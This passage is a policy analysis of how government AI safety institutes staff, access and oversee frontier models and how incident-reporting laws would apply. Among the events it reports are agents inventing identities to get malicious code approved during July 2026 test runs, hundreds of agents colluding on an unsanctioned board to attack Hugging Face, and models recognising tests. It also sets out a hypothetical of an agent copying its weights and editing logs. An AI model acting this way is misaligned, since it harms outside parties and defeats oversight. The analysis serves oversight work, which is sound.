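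An AI safety institute that works on weapons risks needs weapons scientists, who need security clearances because much of what states know about weapons is secret. It also needs ties to intelligence agencies, which may know who is trying to build a weapon, and to health agencies, which would see the first patients. AISI's staff includes former weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

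Testing for loss of control involves examining what an agent does at each step, whereas a chemist or biologist testing for misuse can check a recipe. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the final booking was correct, so they would miss a serious mistake at an earlier step. An institute therefore needs machine-learning researchers who study agents and how humans oversee them, and who can read a long record of actions and explain why the agent left its task. Testing for misuse and for loss of control also requires cybersecurity specialists, because a criminal using a model and an escaping agent can exploit the same software flaws.

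*Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a joint study by the Institute for Law & AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the research group Cambridge ERA, allows a rough check of this overlap. It sorts AI security experts into eight types and lists the types that each of seven hypothetical national security crises would require. All seven would require model evaluators. The two crises in which an agent escapes or pursues goals of its own would also require specialists in how several AI systems interact, but the two biological crises would not. Specialists in defending models against hostile manipulation would be needed in both biological crises but in neither of the runaway-agent crises.

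The typology omits biologists, chemists and emergency managers by design, so it makes the two dangers look more alike than they are. But the interviews for the same study also produced an argument for keeping everybody in one place. Very few people have first-rate knowledge of both AI and biology, and specialists from the two fields need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a common technical language. A weapons scientist and a machine-learning researcher who have already worked together for two years can start on the first day of a crisis.

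Security clearance requirements make hiring harder. Non-citizens cannot get a clearance in the United States, and most of the country's AI researchers with doctorates were born abroad. A rule that suits weapons scientists therefore excludes many of the researchers who would work on loss of control. An institute can avoid part of this problem by keeping some of its testing unclassified. CAISI's tasks in 2025 included leading unclassified evaluations, and much of the research on how AI agents behave doesn't require classified information.

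### Borrowing experts in a crisis

No institute can keep enough staff for every emergency. Leading AI researchers can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal pay is limited to six. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners therefore propose surge capacity, meaning outside experts whom the government can bring in within days or weeks.

American hiring is much slower than that. Federal agencies often take six to nine months to fill critical technical posts, according to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*. Even the faster legal routes routinely take three to six months. Security clearance typically adds several months for access to Secret information and from six months to more than a year for the most sensitive Top Secret material. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies then restrict the new hire's work so tightly that it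 hardly helps.

The study compares three ways of appointing temporary experts and also considers contracts. The table gives the main differences.

| Route | Who can come | Speed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, but not of companies | Usually 3–6 months, sometimes a year | The lender must first sign an agreement |
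| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company employees | Possibly fast, though internal reviews can slow it | No work that the agency's regular staff do |
| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring | Usually anyone, though some categories are narrower | Weeks or months | The agency pays the full salary, and some appointments last only 30 to 60 days |
| Order under a contract signed in advance | Employees of the contractor | Weeks, or up to two months | Contractors may not take government decisions |

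Suppose a model escapes from a company's servers and CAISI wants to borrow an engineer who helped build it. The loan scheme excludes her because she works for a for-profit company. CAISI could appoint her as an expert, but experts may not do the work of regular staff, which at CAISI includes evaluating models. A Schedule A appointment for a critical need could bring her in within weeks if all goes well.

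She probably also owns shares in the company. The government can designate her a "special government employee", a status for people who serve no more than 130 days in a year, and she can then keep her company salary. But criminal law still bars her from working on any matter that would directly and predictably affect her finances or her employer's, as an investigation into the escape surely would. Unless she gets a waiver, the person who knows the system best can't take part in the response. Academics are less likely to hold such shares, but they have less experience with the newest systems and with working at emergency speed. Most of these rules on individuals don't apply to contractors, though agencies still have to watch for conflicts of interest involving the contractors' firms.

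The study recommends that agencies hire experts and get them security clearances before a crisis, let them keep their regular jobs, and call them in when one starts. The most ambitious version is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would train together and have job protection similar to that of military reservists. The study presents it as the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough by itself. The idea also has support outside AI safety research. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, proposes a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists for short terms.

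The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* explains that agencies must hire, onboard and fund the program's recruits. An office with CAISI's budget could afford few of them. Retention is also a problem. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them have since left.

Surge capacity also depends on having a permanent institute. Federal rules require an agency that uses contractors for sensitive work to have employees who can judge that work and develop alternatives. Without such employees, the contractors would in effect make the decisions. Newcomers also normally need a few weeks to get building passes and computers and to learn who gives the orders.

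Borrowed experts will probably be more useful after a misuse attack than during a loss of control. After a biological attack, it could take weeks to trace which models the attackers used and how they got around the safeguards, so an expert who arrives in the third week can still help. By then, a model that is copying itself from one cloud provider to another may have spread beyond the government's reach, so experts on loss of control have to be on staff already, or on call with security clearance.

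### A security agency or a science body

Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with testing for danger. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The bill before the House would order a study of a smaller move, out of NIST but still within Commerce.

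A security agency would suit work on AI misuse. Its staff already have clearances, it receives intelligence about would-be attackers, and some findings, such as a working recipe for anthrax, should stay secret. A president might also take its warnings more seriously than those of a standards office.

Secrecy does more harm to research on loss of control. An account of how an agent deceived its testers gives a terrorist little help, and other developers need it to check their own models for the same behaviour. Some details do have to be withheld for a time, such as an unrepaired software flaw that an agent used to escape. As a civilian agency, CAISSI could share its findings with outside researchers, but analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this would be unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control.

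Security agencies also build their own AI agents. In one of the seven crises in the surge study, the US intelligence community develops an agent for espionage and gives it access to its own weights. The agent breaks out of a test, spreads through classified networks and starts looking for computing power in Europe, Russia and China. An institute inside the intelligence community would have to investigate its parent organisation and would be under pressure to keep the matter from the foreign governments whose help it needed.

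Britain has taken a middle approach with AISI, which developed within a science department and publishes its research, but whose interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer's reporting suggests that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, though neither can compel developers to do anything. This looks like the better arrangement for an institute that has to cover both dangers, but it relies on personal appointments that a later government could easily reverse.

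The American experience suggests that an institute's home department protects it less than one might expect. CAISI stayed in its standards agency, but White House officials still removed its director and halted its reports. The House bill would make the center harder to abolish, but a legal duty to publish would have more directly addressed the order it received in June.

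## Getting access to models, company records and internal systems

Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a developer to cooperate, so both test what companies agree to show them. A tester might get an ordinary customer account, or a company laptop and a desk near the people who train the models. How much access a government needs depends on which danger it is testing for.

### Six levels of access

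1. **Public interface.** Testers use the product that any customer can buy. This helps mainly with misuse, because most attackers would start from the same place, and it shows whether they could get round the safeguards.
2. **A version with the safeguards off.** The developer removes filters and trained refusals. Testers can then measure how much the model itself would add to an attack if the safeguards failed, which is again a question about misuse.
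3. **A pre-release model.** This serves both aims. The developer can still repair weak safeguards before an attacker gets the model, and can hold back an agent that ignores its limits.
4. **Internal deployment records.** Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. The records include logs of what agents did and the alerts they set off. They matter mostly for loss of control, because an agent that works on the developer's own code and computers can do damage there long before any customer uses it.
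5. **Training information.** This covers the data, the tasks and the behaviour that training rewarded. People who study loss of control need it to find out whether a model earned rewards for cheating or for hiding something. Misuse testers have a smaller use for it, such as checking whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the data.
6. **Staff placed inside the company.** Outsiders work there for weeks or months, read internal documents and question employees. Research on loss of control gains most, since an outsider can't request a log without knowing that it exists.

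A tester can have one kind of access without another. AISI has worked with unreleased models and with versions that had their safeguards removed, but The New York Times found in 2026 that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

### What misuse testers need

Misuse testing has worked fairly well with voluntary access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI spent the summer of 2025 attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of the safeguards, model variants with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports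 of weaknesses. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that beat the whole system, and developing one set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

Testers with this much help have advantages that no criminal has, and they need them because opening new accounts after a ban takes time away from finding weaknesses. The American center did similar work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center found two security flaws that, combined with a trick on the AI itself, let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

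All of this comes from OpenAI, which had reason to describe the partnership favorably. The New York Times, however, reported that in spring 2026 AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Repeated testing improves safeguards, but it has not stopped testers from getting past them.

Misuse testers also need secret information about threats. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus when they used AI models than when they used the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. How alarming that is depends on which step has held would-be attackers back so far, and intelligence agencies are more likely than companies to know this. Each side in a misuse test therefore has something the other lacks, which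 helps to explain why developers have cooperated with governments more readily on misuse testing than in other areas.

### What loss-of-control testers need

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is a poor way to look for loss-of-control risks in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

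Governments need access to more than the finished model for three reasons. First, a model may act against its developer during internal deployment, for example by running copies of itself without permission or by corrupting the training of its successor. The Hugging Face breach happened during development, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it. Second, the danger depends on the company as well as the model. A misbehaving agent is much less dangerous where monitoring covers every deployment and somebody reads the alerts. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

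Company records help with the first two problems. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a 2025 pilot, Anthropic shared unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews. METR marked which conclusions relied on this private evidence, so readers could at least see which ones they had to take on trust.

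The work also takes time. To check whether any agent tampered with its monitoring during six months of internal use, someone has to search the logs from that period and then ask engineers to explain the odd entries.

### Access by agreement and by law

Britain and the United States rely on voluntary agreements with developers, which can bring early access to very capable models. In April 2026, Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, and it published findings six days after the model was announced. But a company or a foreign government can cut off such access, as happened to Britain when the Trump administration temporarily kept foreign testers from the newest models.

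Smaller countries get less access. Singapore's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic, for example, covers technical exchanges on evaluation and incident response but not priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Having a safety institute doesn't solve the problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compared the readiness of 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

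The European Union can legally require access. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. It gained these enforcement powers in August 2026.

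On paper, Europe can get access to pre-release models, training information and company records. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it is less certain that these powers reach a model used only by the developer's own staff. Much of the evidence about loss of control comes from such models. The AI Office also needs capable evaluators, because it would learn little from a right to source code if it had nobody able to read it.

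American states have sought company records rather than access to models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials can learn about internal deployment from these summaries, but the companies write them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and it covers weapons and loss of control.

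Illinois's SB 315 uses audits, in which an auditor compares a developer's safety claims with records the public can't see. Audits suit loss-of-control risks, where the failure is often procedural, such as an alert that nobody read. They help less with misuse, because a company can follow all its procedures and still sell a model that gives dangerous information to someone planning a poisoning. A clean audit is also weak evidence of safety when the developer has promised little, because the audit measures the developer against its own promises.

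In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers voluntarily pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public hears. The accord has still had some effect, because OpenAI cited it two months after signing when it gave assessors access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

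### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the delivery

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The table shows what the two companies had agreed to by late November.

| Team | What it examines | Main limits |
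|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
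| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); later, possibly, its monitoring | The first phase covers that one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results on internal-only models; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

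Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

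The rest of Anthropic's programme gives evaluators shallower access. The company is building three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest one investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report. The subject may partly explain the different treatment, since a review of weapons risks needs fewer internal logs and contains more that should stay secret. The approval requirement is harder to justify, because Anthropic could redact dangerous details without controlling the evaluators' conclusions.

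Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic first named as an embedded evaluator, raises a different problem because Anthropic pays it directly for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that nobody with significant other business with a developer should assess that developer. METR is more independent, and in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

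At OpenAI, access falls further short of what was promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential.

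The rules for talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

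Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but says the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. This seems a fair assessment. He is less enthusiastic about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work.

None of these evaluators works for a government. When Transluce finishes, the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and officials may see only the public version. A government that wanted to rely on embedded teams in an emergency would need its own right to see their full findings quickly. It would also have to consider security, because each outsider with deep access is another target for thieves. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

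### What AISI's tests have shown

UK AISI's best-known test of hacking ability, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results for several models, which were given up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

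The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in six of ten attempts and a second range, on which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten. Some of the improvement may be luck, because a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some outside benchmarks used the earlier, weaker version and so made the model look no better than a rival. Testers with pre-release access should therefore find out exactly which version they have, and test again if the developer continues training it.

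The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected systems once inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models beat both trends.

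These results bear on both dangers, since an escaped agent could use the same skills as a criminal.

Another set of tasks, RepliBench, addresses loss of control by testing the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. UK AISI tests each skill in a sealed environment with simulated cloud providers and payment services. A model that fails at a necessary skill probably can't replicate on its own, but UK AISI does not claim that a model that passes every test could. The tests are therefore most informative while models still fail them. Once models pass most of the tasks, testers need a realistic end-to-end trial, which is much riskier to run. In its results from the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI found several of the skills improving, though only in controlled, simplified settings.

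### The runs in July 2026

AISI came close to such a trial by accident. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. To find the models' maximum ability, it gave them open internet access and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, 19 actions in all. In the most serious case, the agent invented online identities to get malicious code approved, but failed because the volunteer reviewing the code refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute's investigation has found no real harm.

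Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By that count, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. As Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also warns, these are not failure rates for products that people can buy, because the conditions were so permissive. The ten runs were also not independent, since most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

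The agents did this to finish the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, which probably encouraged the agents to look for a way around them. But some agents did the same with correct instructions. No agent tried to break out of the sealed environment or attack AISI. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

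The episode shows how testing for misuse can lead to a loss of control over an agent. Misuse testers want open internet access and no filters, since an attacker would have both, but an agent that oversteps can do the most harm under those conditions. AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the agents as they worked. It is now adding real-time monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and it plans to have METR review the incident. A government that builds only a misuse laboratory will still need these protections, so it can't leave the control of agents to a separate body that isn't involved in the laboratory's work.

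### When a model recognises a test

AISI does not know how far the agent in the worst case took its surroundings to be a fictional exercise, and its analysis so far has given mixed results. This uncertainty matters for almost every result about loss of control.

Suppose a model breaks its limits in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see it misbehave in only 1% of runs. In 100 runs, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with under 1% if the model couldn't recognise tests. More runs of the same test would make them more likely to see some misbehaviour, but the measured rate would still be a fifth of the true rate.

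Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a simulation. OpenAI described a test in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them, and one model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the simulation. Although the break-in was real, the result may overstate how dangerously a model would behave if it understood that people could get hurt.

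Tests for misuse are less affected by whether the model realises it is being tested, because the tester asks for something harmful and can see whether the model provides it. The exception is a model that deliberately does badly because it recognises a test of dangerous abilities.

Testers can try to make tests more realistic, but after July 2026 they have good reason to do so carefully. They can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and Transluce will get OpenAI's raw reasoning records for its pilot. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, so one of Apollo's four questions at OpenAI is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Another is whether any model has already tried to subvert its controls during internal use. To answer that, Apollo needs records of ordinary work, which the models had less reason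 to think was a test.

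## Setting the trigger for mandatory incident reports

An evaluator working inside Anthropic may notice an agent misbehaving, but officials usually learn of it only if the company tells them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, describes informal briefings, useful to both sides, in which developers tell agencies about a new capability or early results from their own tests. These briefings depend on goodwill, and a company may be less willing to give one when its own agents have broken into someone else's servers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore made some reports compulsory.

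Each of their laws contains a reporting trigger, the legal test for whether a developer must report an event. Nearly all current triggers are met only after an injury or serious damage.

### The rules in four jurisdictions

The table's American rows follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the European duties.

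| Rule | Who reports | What event | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Any developer that has trained, or started training, a frontier model | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
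| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | The AI Office | Without undue delay; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
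| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | A "serious incident" | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | As soon as the provider establishes a causal link, and within 15 days at most; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure |

The three American laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any one of these:

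1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

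The thresholds are uneven. A single injury is enough when a developer loses control of a model. When a person uses a model to make a weapon, the second kind normally applies, and "catastrophic risk" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On the most natural reading, if a model helped plan a nerve-agent attack that killed 30 people, the attack would not be a critical safety incident. Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is hurt.

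In the EU, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so a smaller attack could qualify in the EU than in California. But the Act's definition has no equivalent of the fourth American kind of incident.

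It is unclear whether the EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed Article 73, which requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report incidents. The package postponed many duties for these systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring. Hennis treats all the high-risk rules as not yet applying, but the date he gives, 2 December 2027, is for Article 26, which binds the organisations that use the systems, so it does not settle when suppliers must start reporting. The question matters little for frontier developers, because their reporting duty under Article 55 already applies.

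The penalties for failing to report are small. In New York, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first penalty is less than 0.2% of one year's revenue. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) lists the same maximums for Illinois. A company that fears a lawsuit or a delayed product launch might find it cheaper not to report.

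### Washington's voluntary rules

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. In October 2026 the federal government began to fill this gap without legislation.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Most later discussion relies on its two definitions. In a control incident, agents breach their operator's limits without being instructed to. This can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

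The definition covers much more than hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes an unapproved payment.

According to National Law Review, the practices recommend that a developer first warn everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including third parties that were not the final target. The developer should then meet its legal duties, and finally share information on control incidents and near misses voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agents did without permission and why, since a list of compromised computers would not explain their behavior.

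The White House has been blunter. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to complete failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, then said developers must immediately disclose any incident involving their models and quickly repair the harm. The paper adds that at its first formal meeting, the day before the agencies published their practices, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report hacks and similar incidents to federal officials.

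"Must" is a strong word for a demand without a clear statute behind it. But the task force's remit usefully includes jailbreaks, which the agencies' definition excludes. In a jailbreak, a person tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.

### Waiting for harm or reporting a breach of control

A trigger based on harm is easy to apply. Hospitals count casualties and insurers value damage, so a developer can't easily dispute that the event happened. The trigger also suits investigations after a mass-casualty attack. Officials will hear about the attack from the emergency services, and the developer's report adds details they can't get elsewhere, such as which model the attackers used and how they got past its safeguards.

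Loss of control may give no such signal. If an agent copies itself or tampers with its monitoring software, nobody outside the company can see this. By the time there is an injury to report, the agent may be running where the developer can't reach it.

The deadline matters as much as the trigger. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an agent doing routine coding work for its developer copies the model's weights to a rented server and edits a log to hide the transfer. On 10 March an engineer notices a gap in the log, and by 12 March her team is sure that no employee or outside hacker was responsible. On 24 March the copy starts breaking into other organisations' networks. On 26 March a hospital's computers fail and a patient dies.

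| Trigger | Deadline | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 72 hours after the death | 29 March |
| Breach of control | 15 days after the team is sure | 27 March |
| Breach of control | 72 hours after the team is sure | 15 March |

The government gets a warning before the copy starts to act only under the last combination, which leaves nine days to find the server. Even with the earlier trigger, a report with a 15-day deadline can still arrive a day after the death.

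Under the actual state laws, the event could be a critical safety incident of the fourth kind because the agent deceived the developer by editing the log, provided the company accepts that this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois would then require a report within 72 hours. If the agent had copied the weights without deceiving the developer, no duty to report would arise until somebody was injured.

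A trigger based on breaches of control also misses some dangerous behavior by users. Suppose a customer repeatedly asks a model how to make a nerve agent, the model refuses, and the developer closes the account. This is not a control incident, because no AI agent exceeded its limits, and it is not a critical safety incident, because nobody died. The police would still want to know who the customer was. A government that cares about both dangers needs a second early trigger, for serious attempts at misuse.

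New York's first version of the RAISE Act came close to having both. In the text that the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, the figure of 100 deaths or serious injuries defined "critical harm", but a report did not have to wait for it. Developers also had to report four kinds of event if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
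- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

The agent that copied its weights would fit the first of these and probably the second and third, whether or not it edited the log. The customer who wanted a nerve agent might fit the fourth, although the evidence of increased risk would be weaker because he didn't get an answer.

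Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, largely to match California's. She had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the test of reasonable belief. They did not keep the wider trigger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, eight days after the effective date Counsel Stack gives for the original. New York therefore has a shorter reporting deadline than California for the same narrow set of events.

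### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which injured nobody, on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them. METR's inquiry found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

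The breach matches two of the causes in California's definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But it was too small to meet the definition, since it caused no casualties and far less than $1 billion in damage. It therefore doesn't count as the second kind of critical safety incident, and it doesn't count as the first or third because no one was injured.

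It is debatable whether this was an incident of the fourth kind. The statute excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so that exclusion may not apply. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They used stolen credentials to fool Hugging Face's servers, but the statute concerns deception "against the frontier developer". Their secret message board looks more like deception of OpenAI, though a lawyer could argue that they used a channel OpenAI had failed to close. Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the company could deny that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

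GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* cites the state's conclusion that the breach fell below its threshold. That conclusion is defensible under the law's wording, but it shows how little the wording covers, since it is hard to think of a clearer warning about control that would injure nobody. As of the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

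New York and Illinois would give the same answer from January 2027, because they use the same definition. Their shorter reporting deadline would matter only if the breach counted under that definition. If the deadline had run from 20 July, a report would have been due by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. Hugging Face had told the public long before then, so the report would have been useful for naming the source of the attack.

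New York's original text would probably have required a report, because hundreds of agents did something no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed. The incident would also have had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but that is easier to show than deception under California's test.

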